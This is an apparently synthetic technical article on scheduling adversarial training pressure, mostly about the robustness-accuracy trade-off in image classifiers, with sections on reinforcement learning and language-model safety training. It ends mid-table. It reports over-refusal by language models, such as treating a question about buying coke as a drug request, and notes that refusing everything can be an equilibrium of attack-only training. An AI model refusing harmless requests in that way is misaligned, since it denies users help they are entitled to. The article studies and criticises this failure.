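# Scheduling adversarial pressure during training without inducing excessive caution

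## What is adversarial pressure in training, and when is a model too cautious?

In adversarial training, developers train a machine learning model on inputs built to make it fail. The technique began with image classifiers. Researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, so they added such altered pictures to the training data. Developers now also use the technique on agents that learn to act, such as simulated robots, and on language models, which some users try to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

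The technique has a side effect. A classifier that withstands altered images often does worse on unaltered ones, an agent trained against a hostile opponent may play too safe, and a language model trained on attacks may refuse harmless questions. The size of this side effect depends partly on the adversarial pressure, which is how strong, frequent and adaptive the attacks are during training. A schedule is a rule for changing that pressure over time. Developers either fix the rule in advance or tie it to the model's progress. A curriculum is a schedule that orders the training material by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. The defender is the model being trained, and the attacker is whatever produces the attacks, such as a short algorithm or a second model.

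### The minimax problem

To train an ordinary classifier, developers adjust its parameters until its average error on labelled examples is low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that calculation. For a training set of n examples, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

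Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training example i consists of an input xᵢ (an image, written as a list of pixel values) and its correct label yᵢ. Dividing the sum by n gives the average over all the examples. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker can add any perturbation δᵢ from the set 𝒮 to each input. For images, 𝒮 usually contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget.

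In the formula's inner step, the parameters stay fixed while the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer step, the developer adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those worst cases. A model with a low loss at the worst point in 𝒮 has a low loss everywhere in 𝒮, so solving the problem well gives a guarantee against every permitted attack, including ones nobody has thought of, but not against attacks outside 𝒮.

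Nobody can calculate the worst δ for a large network exactly, so the attacker has to search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget, computes for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the loss, and moves every pixel a small fixed step in the harmful direction. If a step carries the image outside the budget, the algorithm pulls it back to the nearest permitted image, and this is the "projection". It then repeats the process from the new point. For a single image x with label y, one step is

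$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel), sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and Π is the projection. Training alternates between the two problems: attack a batch of images with PGD, update the parameters on the altered batch, take the next batch.

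To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse inputs. They also trained networks against the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that needs less compute. At large perturbation budgets, these networks learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

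On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same group trained a network with a budget of 8, on a pixel scale that runs to 255, and seven PGD steps of size 2. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labelled correctly, was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy, the share it labelled correctly after a 20-step PGD attack, was 45.8%. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, about eight points higher. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the difference was under half a point (99.2% against 98.8%). These figures are old, but *Robust Alignment* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the approach most widely recognised as effective for making networks robust.

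### Agents and language models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns without correct labels. It observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) added a second agent as an adversary. In their simulations, a robot learns to walk or hop while the adversary pushes at its feet or torso, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The two take turns learning, with one agent's policy fixed while the other's improves. Mathematically, this is the problem above with the signs switched, because the defender maximises a reward, whereas the classifier minimised a loss.

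Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, and later training shapes it into an assistant. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form of safety training, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes such a process at OpenAI. The model first learns to imitate good answers, then produces its own, and separate reward models grade them. An attack here is a prompt meant to draw out a harmful response. People, search algorithms and other language models can all write such prompts.

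### What a schedule can change

The most direct way to adjust adversarial pressure is to change the attack's strength. For images, developers can increase the perturbation budget ε or give PGD more steps. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) measures strength by how close an attack comes to the true worst case, so more steps make an attack stronger within the same budget. Its schedule strengthens the attack once accuracy on held-out images has failed to improve for ten passes through the data. For a simulated robot, developers can change how much force the adversary can apply. Pinto and colleagues note that training against an adversary with no force is ordinary reinforcement learning, while an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

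Developers can also change the share of attacks in the training data. Mądry and colleagues replace every training image with an attacked version. Earlier work mixed clean and attacked images, according to *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a survey, and some later methods control the ratio within each batch. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) weights the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images equally, at one half each. For a language model, the comparable choice is how many harmless requests to include alongside the harmful ones.

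When to start applying pressure is a separate choice. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared language models given safety data from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%.

Adversarial pressure also depends on whether the attacker adapts. Pinto and colleagues warn that a defender can overfit to a fixed adversary, learning to counter its particular attacks and little else. Co-training, in which attacker and defender learn together, is meant to prevent this, and *GPT-Red* (2026) compares an attacker that keeps learning alongside its defenders with frozen attackers. An attacker that learns can also get stronger without any change to the settings, so co-training has a built-in schedule even when the developer hasn't specified one.

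The last lever is what the developer rewards. Strictly speaking the reward is no part of the attack, but it decides what the defender gains from each way of surviving one. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, traced the evasiveness of an earlier Anthropic assistant to this source: the crowdworkers who rated its answers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Yuan and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their method scores each answer for safety, s, and for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and pays the product

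$$r = h \cdot s$$

A dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is, because s is zero. A curt refusal of an innocent question scores near zero, because h is close to zero. When the model has to refuse, it can still score well by explaining why and offering a safe alternative.

### Three forms of excessive caution

For an image classifier, "excessive caution" loosely means lost clean accuracy, or more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as still hard to handle, and researchers disagree about its cause.

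In reinforcement learning, the corresponding failure is an over-conservative policy, which performs worse in realistic conditions in order to do better in conditions that will hardly ever occur. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller. If the adversary can set the simulation's physical parameters to impossible values, the controller has to fly worse in the real world to improve its worst case under those values. The problem is that the set of permitted attacks includes unrealistic ones. The same can happen with images. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey, which no classifier can label.

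A language model is too cautious when it refuses harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The question resembles a threat only in its wording. In *XSTest*, a set of test prompts for over-refusal, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report that a 2023 model treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs.

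Developers need two measurements to detect over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that draw a harmful response, and benign compliance is the share of harmless test requests that the model answers. A model that refuses more attacks and answers just as many harmless requests has become safer without becoming too cautious. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the risk of an overly cautious model as just as real as the risk of a harmful one.

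### Where the analogy is loose

A standard image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of classes, so it cannot decline to answer. The nearest it comes to blanket refusal is giving the same class for every image. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained very small networks against PGD, although ordinary training would have made the same networks accurate. No perturbation can change a constant answer, but with ten equally common classes it is right only one time in ten, with or without an attack. The training objective already penalises constant answers because the loss depends on the correct label y, and a network with enough capacity can do better.

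A language model trained only on harmful prompts can get a perfect score by refusing everything. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves this for a game in which every request is malicious and the defender loses points only for unsafe behaviour. The best possible result is zero failures, and a defender that refuses every request achieves it against any attacker. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Training could therefore converge to an equilibrium, as intended, and still produce an assistant that refuses every request, including harmless ones.

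A more reassuring theorem, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap because it guarantees safety but not helpfulness. It shows that if the attacker and defender reach equilibrium in their game, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe. The proof assumes that a bare refusal scores exactly zero, so refusing also meets the standard. The paper's training method goes beyond the theorem by having the attacker rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious and penalizing the defender for refusing them.

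Unlike classifiers, language models can partly comply with a request, for example by giving a general explanation that leaves out operational detail. Yuan and colleagues train models to do this when a request could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Partial answers make excessive caution harder to measure, because whether a general answer to a chemistry question is sensible or too cautious depends on who is asking and why, which the model often cannot tell.

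The idea of a budget also transfers poorly from images to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that a limit such as 8/255 per pixel makes sense for images because the altered picture must still show the same thing; turning a cat into a dog is not an attack. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever prompt produced it, so there is no natural limit on the prompt. Developers therefore can't make the pressure on a language model a tenth stronger by raising such a limit. They can give an attacker more attempts or more training, but they can measure the strength of the resulting attacks only by their success rate, which also changes as the defender learns.

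"Harmful" has no formal definition either, and developers commonly use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues report that many of these graders count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply contains nothing dangerous. If such a grader supplies the training reward, the defender loses reward for giving a safe and useful reply to a suspicious prompt, but not for refusing.

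## Why does training against an adversary cost ordinary performance?

The drop in ordinary performance from adversarial training is easiest to study in image classifiers, because clean accuracy and robust accuracy both have exact definitions there. The cause of the drop is disputed, and it matters for scheduling. No training method can remove the drop if it comes from the data itself, but a better method, perhaps with a better schedule, could reduce it if the cause is a shortage of training images or faults in the method.

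### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which the cost is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features, the numbers from which the classifier has to guess the label. The first feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. With p = 0.95, it is right 95% of the time. The other d features are weak. Each comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 whose centre is only slightly on the label's side of zero, at a small distance η:

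$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

With 10,000 weak features, for example, η could be 0.03. Each feature would then have the right sign only about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts its mean three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features, because together they predict the label better than the reliable feature does.

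Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06 here. The attacker moves each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. The weak features then look exactly like those of an example from the other class, and their average gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The first feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

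Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against such an attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The figure of 19% comes from the examples on which the first feature and the weak features disagree. In 5% of unaltered examples, the first feature is wrong and the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on 1% of all examples, so even if every mistake falls within this group, it follows the first feature on only a fifth of the group. An attack changes the weak features so that they disagree with the first feature in the other 95% of examples too. These altered examples are indistinguishable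 to the classifier from the original 5%, so it again follows the first feature a fifth of the time. The first feature is now correct, so the classifier gets a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19% of all examples.

More data would not help, because the bound applies to every possible classifier, including one that knows the distributions exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for a simple linear classifier, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about four points because the classifier learns to ignore evidence that is informative but easy to manipulate.

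Real images may not resemble this task, but Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to weakly informative features, while a robust one ignored them. They also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training images, most clearly on MNIST, because the attacked copies act as extra data. As they added images, this benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy.

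### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error, R_rob, is 100% minus the robust accuracy, and the natural error, R_nat, is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error, R_bdy, covers examples that the classifier gets right without an attack but that lie close enough to its decision boundary, where its answer changes, for a permitted perturbation to push them across.

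The two parts can conflict. Zhang and colleagues imagine a line cut into strips as wide as the perturbation budget, with labels alternating between positive and negative. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move a point into the next strip. A classifier that labels everything positive is wrong half the time, but it has no boundary to cross. Its robust error is therefore also 50%, which makes it the better classifier if only the worst case counts.

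Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x),\,f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x. The second compares the classifier's answers on x and on the attacked version x′, and grows when they differ. Because the second term does not include the correct label y, it pulls the two answers together even when the answer on x is wrong, as Bai and colleagues point out. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the terms. In the example with the strips, a very small weight leads to the classifier that labels every strip correctly, and a very large one leads to the classifier that always gives the same answer.

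Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs, with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier.

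Changing the weight trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but a different method can improve both. With a larger network and a weight of 1, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues list 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method under the same kind of attack. If the older method had already reached a limit set by the data, no other method could have beaten it on both measures, so at least some of its loss of clean accuracy came from the method.

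### Too little data, or the wrong training?

Images of different classes in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, differ by more than the usual perturbation budget, so similarity between classes doesn't rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far each test image was from the closest training image of another class, using the largest difference in any one pixel value as the distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest distance was 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and 0.11 for SVHN. The usual budget is 0.031, about a seventh of the first distance and less than a third of the second.

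If images of different classes are always separated by at least 2r, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class makes no mistakes on unaltered images, and no perturbation smaller than r can change its answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't inherent in these image collections. Their conclusion doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because that task's bell curves overlap. The bound for that task applies only to attacks strong enough to make the weak features look like those of the other class.

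Although such a classifier exists, training on a limited number of images may not find it. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of ordinary performance to this difficulty. Their adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's gap was about 50 points. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. With standard adversarial training, clean accuracy there rose by 1.7 points but robust accuracy fell slightly.

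A shortage of data could explain gaps like these. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) analyses a simple task in which a single training example is enough for good clean accuracy but good robust accuracy requires many more. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, extended the explanation to clean accuracy. They found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, most clearly on MNIST, so the effect of more data seems to depend on the task.

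Raghunathan and colleagues also explain how extra training examples can do harm even when their labels are correct. In a simplified version of their example, a learner predicts a number from two inputs, a and b, by giving each a weight. The true answer always equals a, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. Among the weights that fit its data, the learner picks those with the lowest sum of squares. Before it has any data on these inputs, it sets both weights to 0. It is then given one correct example, in which a, b and the answer are all 1, and its weights become 0.5 and 0.5. The weight on a has improved, but the weight on b, which was correct, is now wrong. If the variance of b across the test examples is more than three times that of a, the average squared error goes up. Attacked copies of training images can have the same effect as this extra example. With enough varied data, only the true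 weights fit, and the harm disappears.

Raghunathan and colleagues propose robust self-training as a remedy. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images, then adversarially trains a second network on both the original and the newly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, this raised clean accuracy from the 87.3% of standard adversarial training to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. For linear regression, they prove that the method never increases the ordinary error. Neural networks still lost some clean accuracy, since ordinary training with the same extra images reached 96.4%.

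Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took the remedy much further. They trained a network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, about ten thousand times the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set. Its clean accuracy was 93.7%, compared with close to 100% for the best ordinary classifiers. Its robust accuracy was 73.7% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They predict from hundreds of smaller training runs that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much data and computing power developers use.

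To find out why, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. By the team's criteria, 727 of them no longer clearly showed the object named by the label. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like a different class. This weakens the argument from separation, because a perturbation within the usual budget can make a low-resolution horse stop looking like a horse, even though unaltered photographs of different classes may be far apart in pixel values. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few people.

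Theorists have not settled the question either. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses Nakkiran's proposal that robust classifiers have to be more complex than classifiers that are only accurate, so accuracy suffers when the models are too simple. The very small networks of Mądry and colleagues, which assigned every image to the same class, are consistent with this proposal. By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in all but one special case of its data model, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

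*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports that robust models are still substantially less accurate on unaltered images, even when the architecture is the same. The exception is CIFAR-10 when attacks are limited by the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. In that setting, some robust models match or beat the ordinary reference model on unaltered images. The loss of accuracy on the same images can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on which attacks the developer defends against.

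### Weaker attacks on some images

Standard adversarial training gives every image the same perturbation budget. *Robust Alignment* presents evidence that some of this pressure achieves nothing. Its experiments focus on "boundary samples", the training images that the classifier labels correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the normal budget can cause it to mislabel. Some earlier methods gave these images extra weight on the grounds that they shape the decision boundary, while others attacked them less.

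Researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the attack on one group of images at a time. Cutting the perturbation of boundary samples to a tenth, or removing it, barely changed the final robust accuracy, and a suitably weak perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the remaining images sharply reduced robust accuracy. Their explanation is that full-strength attacks on boundary samples contain no pattern the network can learn, so the network bends its decision boundary around individual images and does worse on new ones.

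The resulting method, RAAT, uses a reduced, fixed perturbation for boundary samples. It also adds a second term to the loss. The algorithm makes two randomly modified copies of an image, for example by cropping or flipping it, attacks both and blends the results. The network's prediction on this blend should match the blend of its predictions on the two copies before the attack. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows, with AutoAttack as the test of robustness:

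| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (larger) | Standard adversarial training | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (larger) | TRADES | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (larger) | RAAT | 87.5% | 51.8% |

On the smaller network, RAAT beat standard adversarial training by 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy. On the larger one, clean accuracy stayed the same and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. A version built on a stronger existing method reached 82.8% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy, against 82.3% and 50.8% for the most robust earlier method in the comparison. These gains are small next to the total loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training, which on CIFAR-10 is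 still around ten points for networks of this size without extra data. But they show that a developer can remove some pressure without losing robustness, in this case by attacking certain images less. Attack schedules instead reduce the pressure at certain times during training.

### How common are attacks in use?

Robust accuracy measures how often a classifier is right when an attacker has altered every input. Yang and colleagues note that real systems mostly receive ordinary inputs. A self-driving car, for example, sees many normal street signs and very few tampered ones. This changes which classifier is preferable. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier that averages the weak features is right on nearly all unaltered examples and wrong on nearly all attacked ones, while the classifier that uses the first feature is right 95% of the time on both. If all mistakes are equally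 bad, the averaging classifier does better overall as long as attackers alter fewer than about 5% of the inputs.

The same reasoning applies to a language model deciding whether to answer a request. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Answering a harmless request earns 1 point, refusing any request earns 0, and answering a harmful request costs 9. If q is the chance that a request is harmful, the expected score for answering is

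$$(1-q)\cdot 1 - q\cdot 9 = 1 - 10q$$

This is above zero when q is below 10%, so the model should answer below that level and refuse above it.

Suppose the request contains wording that is four times as common in attacks as in harmless requests. The wording alone doesn't settle how likely harm is, because that also depends on the base rate π, the share of attacks among all requests. By Bayes' rule,

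$$q = \frac{4\pi}{4\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

If attacks make up 1% of traffic, the probability q that the request is an attack is 0.04/1.03, or 3.9%, and the model should answer. q rises to 80% if attacks make up half of traffic, and the model should then refuse. The right decision changes from answering to refusing when attacks reach about 2.7% of traffic.

Developers who want a model to see many attacks may well train it on an even mix of attacks and harmless requests. In that mix, refusing requests with suspicious wording is correct, and training rewards it. But the same behavior lowers performance in use if only 1% of requests are attacks. Suppose the wording occurs in 40% of attacks and 10% of harmless requests. Among 10,000 requests in use, 40 attacks and 990 harmless requests will contain it. Refusing them all avoids a loss of 360 points on the attacks but gives up 990 points on the harmless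 requests. The model refuses too often because it learned the base rate of attacks in training, which is much higher than the rate in use. Training on attacks alone is the extreme case, because it rewards refusing everything.

Developers can correct this and keep the even mix of attacks and harmless requests by weighting each harmless request 99 times as heavily as each attack, which matches a service where attacks are 1% of traffic. They need to estimate the real base rate of attacks and judge how bad a harmful answer would be. If the penalty for a harmful answer is 99 points instead of 9, the cut-off for refusing falls from a 10% chance of harm to 1%, and the model should refuse the suspicious wording even when attacks are rare. The base rate can also change, because once attackers learn that the model answers requests with a certain wording, they will use that wording more often, which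 will raise the chance that such a request is harmful.

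## Does it help to start with weak attacks and strengthen them?

Standard adversarial training attacks every image at full strength from the first batch, before the network has learned to label even unaltered images. From 2018 onwards, researchers tried starting with weaker attacks or none. For networks trained from scratch, these schedules cut computing time and sometimes raised clean accuracy by a few points. Gains in robust accuracy were mostly small, and some disappeared under stronger test attacks. Schedules make a much larger difference when developers start from a network already trained on ordinary images.

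### Adding steps as the network improves

Curriculum adversarial training (Cai et al., 2018) divides training into lessons. Lesson 0 uses unaltered images, lesson 1 uses one-step PGD, and each later lesson adds a step, up to seven for CIFAR-10 and ten for SVHN. During each lesson, the algorithm tracks the share of held-out images that the network labels correctly under every attack up to the current strength. When that share stops rising, the algorithm restores the best version of the network and starts the next lesson.

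This basic version had two faults. The first was forgetting. On SVHN, a network's accuracy against six-step PGD was almost 100% after lesson 7 but fell below 10% during lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore filled each batch with equal numbers of images attacked at each strength used so far. The second fault was that the network failed against attacks stronger than those in its training, so they rounded every pixel to one of 16 values before the network received the image. This leaves an attacker far fewer distinct images to choose from.

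An image counted as correctly labelled only if the network withstood every attack in a set that included PGD with up to 100 steps. By this measure, the full method reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10 with the best network, compared with 46.2% for standard adversarial training. On SVHN, the same type of network reached 74.6%, compared with 40.4%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.4%, about five points lower than with ordinary training.

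The gain did not come from the curriculum alone, as their results for a second network on CIFAR-10 make clear:

| Training method (ResNet-50) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.4% |
| Standard, with rounding | 46.3% |
| Curriculum only | 41.1% |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 2.9% |
| Curriculum and rounding | 62.8% |
| Curriculum, mixed batches and rounding | 65.9% |

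Without rounding, the curriculum did worse than standard training. Adding mixed batches raised accuracy to 73% against attacks of the strengths used in training, but stronger attacks then fooled the network almost every time. Rounding is also a reason to doubt the high figures. A small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient gives an attacker little guidance even where harmful images exist. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already broken rounding when it was the only defence.

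### Measuring how far an attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, objected that the number of steps is a poor measure of strength. After the same number of steps, the attack on one image may be close to the worst case while the attack on another is still weak, and extra steps can overshoot. They proposed a measure for each image, the first-order stationary condition:

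$$c(x^k)=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \langle x-x^k,\ g\rangle=\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\ g\rangle$$

Here x⁰ is the unaltered image, xᵏ is the image after k steps, 𝒳 is the set of images within the budget ε, and g is the gradient of the loss at xᵏ. The angle brackets denote a dot product, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The value c estimates how much further the attacker could raise the loss if the gradient stayed the same.

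In a two-pixel image, for example, the budget might be 8 and the gradient 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. If the attack has moved the first pixel by +5 and the second by −8, then c = 8 × 3 − (10 + 8) = 6. The second pixel is at its limit, but the first can still move by 3, and each unit adds 2 to the loss. Once the first pixel reaches +8, c is zero and the attack has converged, so a lower c means a stronger attack.

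Wang and colleagues found that, in standard adversarial training, PGD converged best in the early epochs (passes through the training data), when the network was easiest to fool. When they replaced PGD with a weaker single-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network was more robust. They suggest that very hard examples may stop a network from learning useful features if they come too early.

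Dynamic adversarial training turns this finding into a schedule. In epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once its c falls below

$$c_t=\max\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\ 0\right)$$

The threshold starts at c_max (0.5 in the experiments) and falls linearly to zero at epoch T′ (100 for CIFAR-10). From then on, every attack runs for the full ten steps. With a small network on CIFAR-10, this method reached 72.2% clean accuracy and 42.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 66.3% and 40.0% for standard adversarial training. The step-counting curriculum had almost the same clean accuracy, 72.4%, but reached only 40.1% under PGD.

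### Stopping an attack soon after it succeeds

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes friendly adversarial training, which runs PGD until the network mislabels the image, then for up to three more steps. If the network never mislabels the image, PGD runs for its full number of steps. A more robust network takes more steps to fool, so the attacks become stronger without the developer setting a timetable or measuring convergence.

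They stop the attack early because full-strength PGD often pushes an image far past the decision boundary, into the region where the network places ordinary images of another class. When they plotted a late layer's outputs for two classes, the fully attacked images were heavily mixed, while the images from early-stopped attacks were much less mixed. A network that has to label such mixtures correctly may lose accuracy on the ordinary images nearby.

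They compared their method with the published results for the earlier ones on a WideResNet, a larger network. All the tests used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8. The last column is a variant of PGD named after its designers, Carlini and Wagner, which tries to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one:

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
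| Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, training budget 8 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, training budget 16 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

The curriculum scored far below the 69% under PGD that Cai and colleagues reported for a different network. Its clean accuracy was ten points below that of standard training. The dynamic schedule gained almost three points under PGD but only half a point under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and it lost two points of clean accuracy.

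With the same training budget as the standard method, friendly training gained two points of clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. With twice the budget, it gained two to four points of robust accuracy instead. Ordinary training of a WideResNet reaches 95.2% clean accuracy, so friendly training at a budget of 8 recovered only about a quarter of what the standard method loses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore go further than their results when they conclude that robustness need not compromise ordinary performance.

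### Saving time by starting without attacks

Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training because each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, measured 2.2 hours for ordinary training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and 14.7 hours for adversarial training with ten-step PGD on the same two processors. They also found that a fully trained network classified the attacks PGD had produced in the early epochs of its training almost as accurately as unaltered images, which suggests that much of the early computing time was wasted.

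Delayed adversarial training starts with only unaltered images. After each epoch, the algorithm compares the training loss with its average over a set number of previous epochs. When the two differ by less than a chosen percentage, it switches to full-strength PGD on every image.

| Data and network | Method | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Standard | 14.7 | 86.8% | 48.5% |
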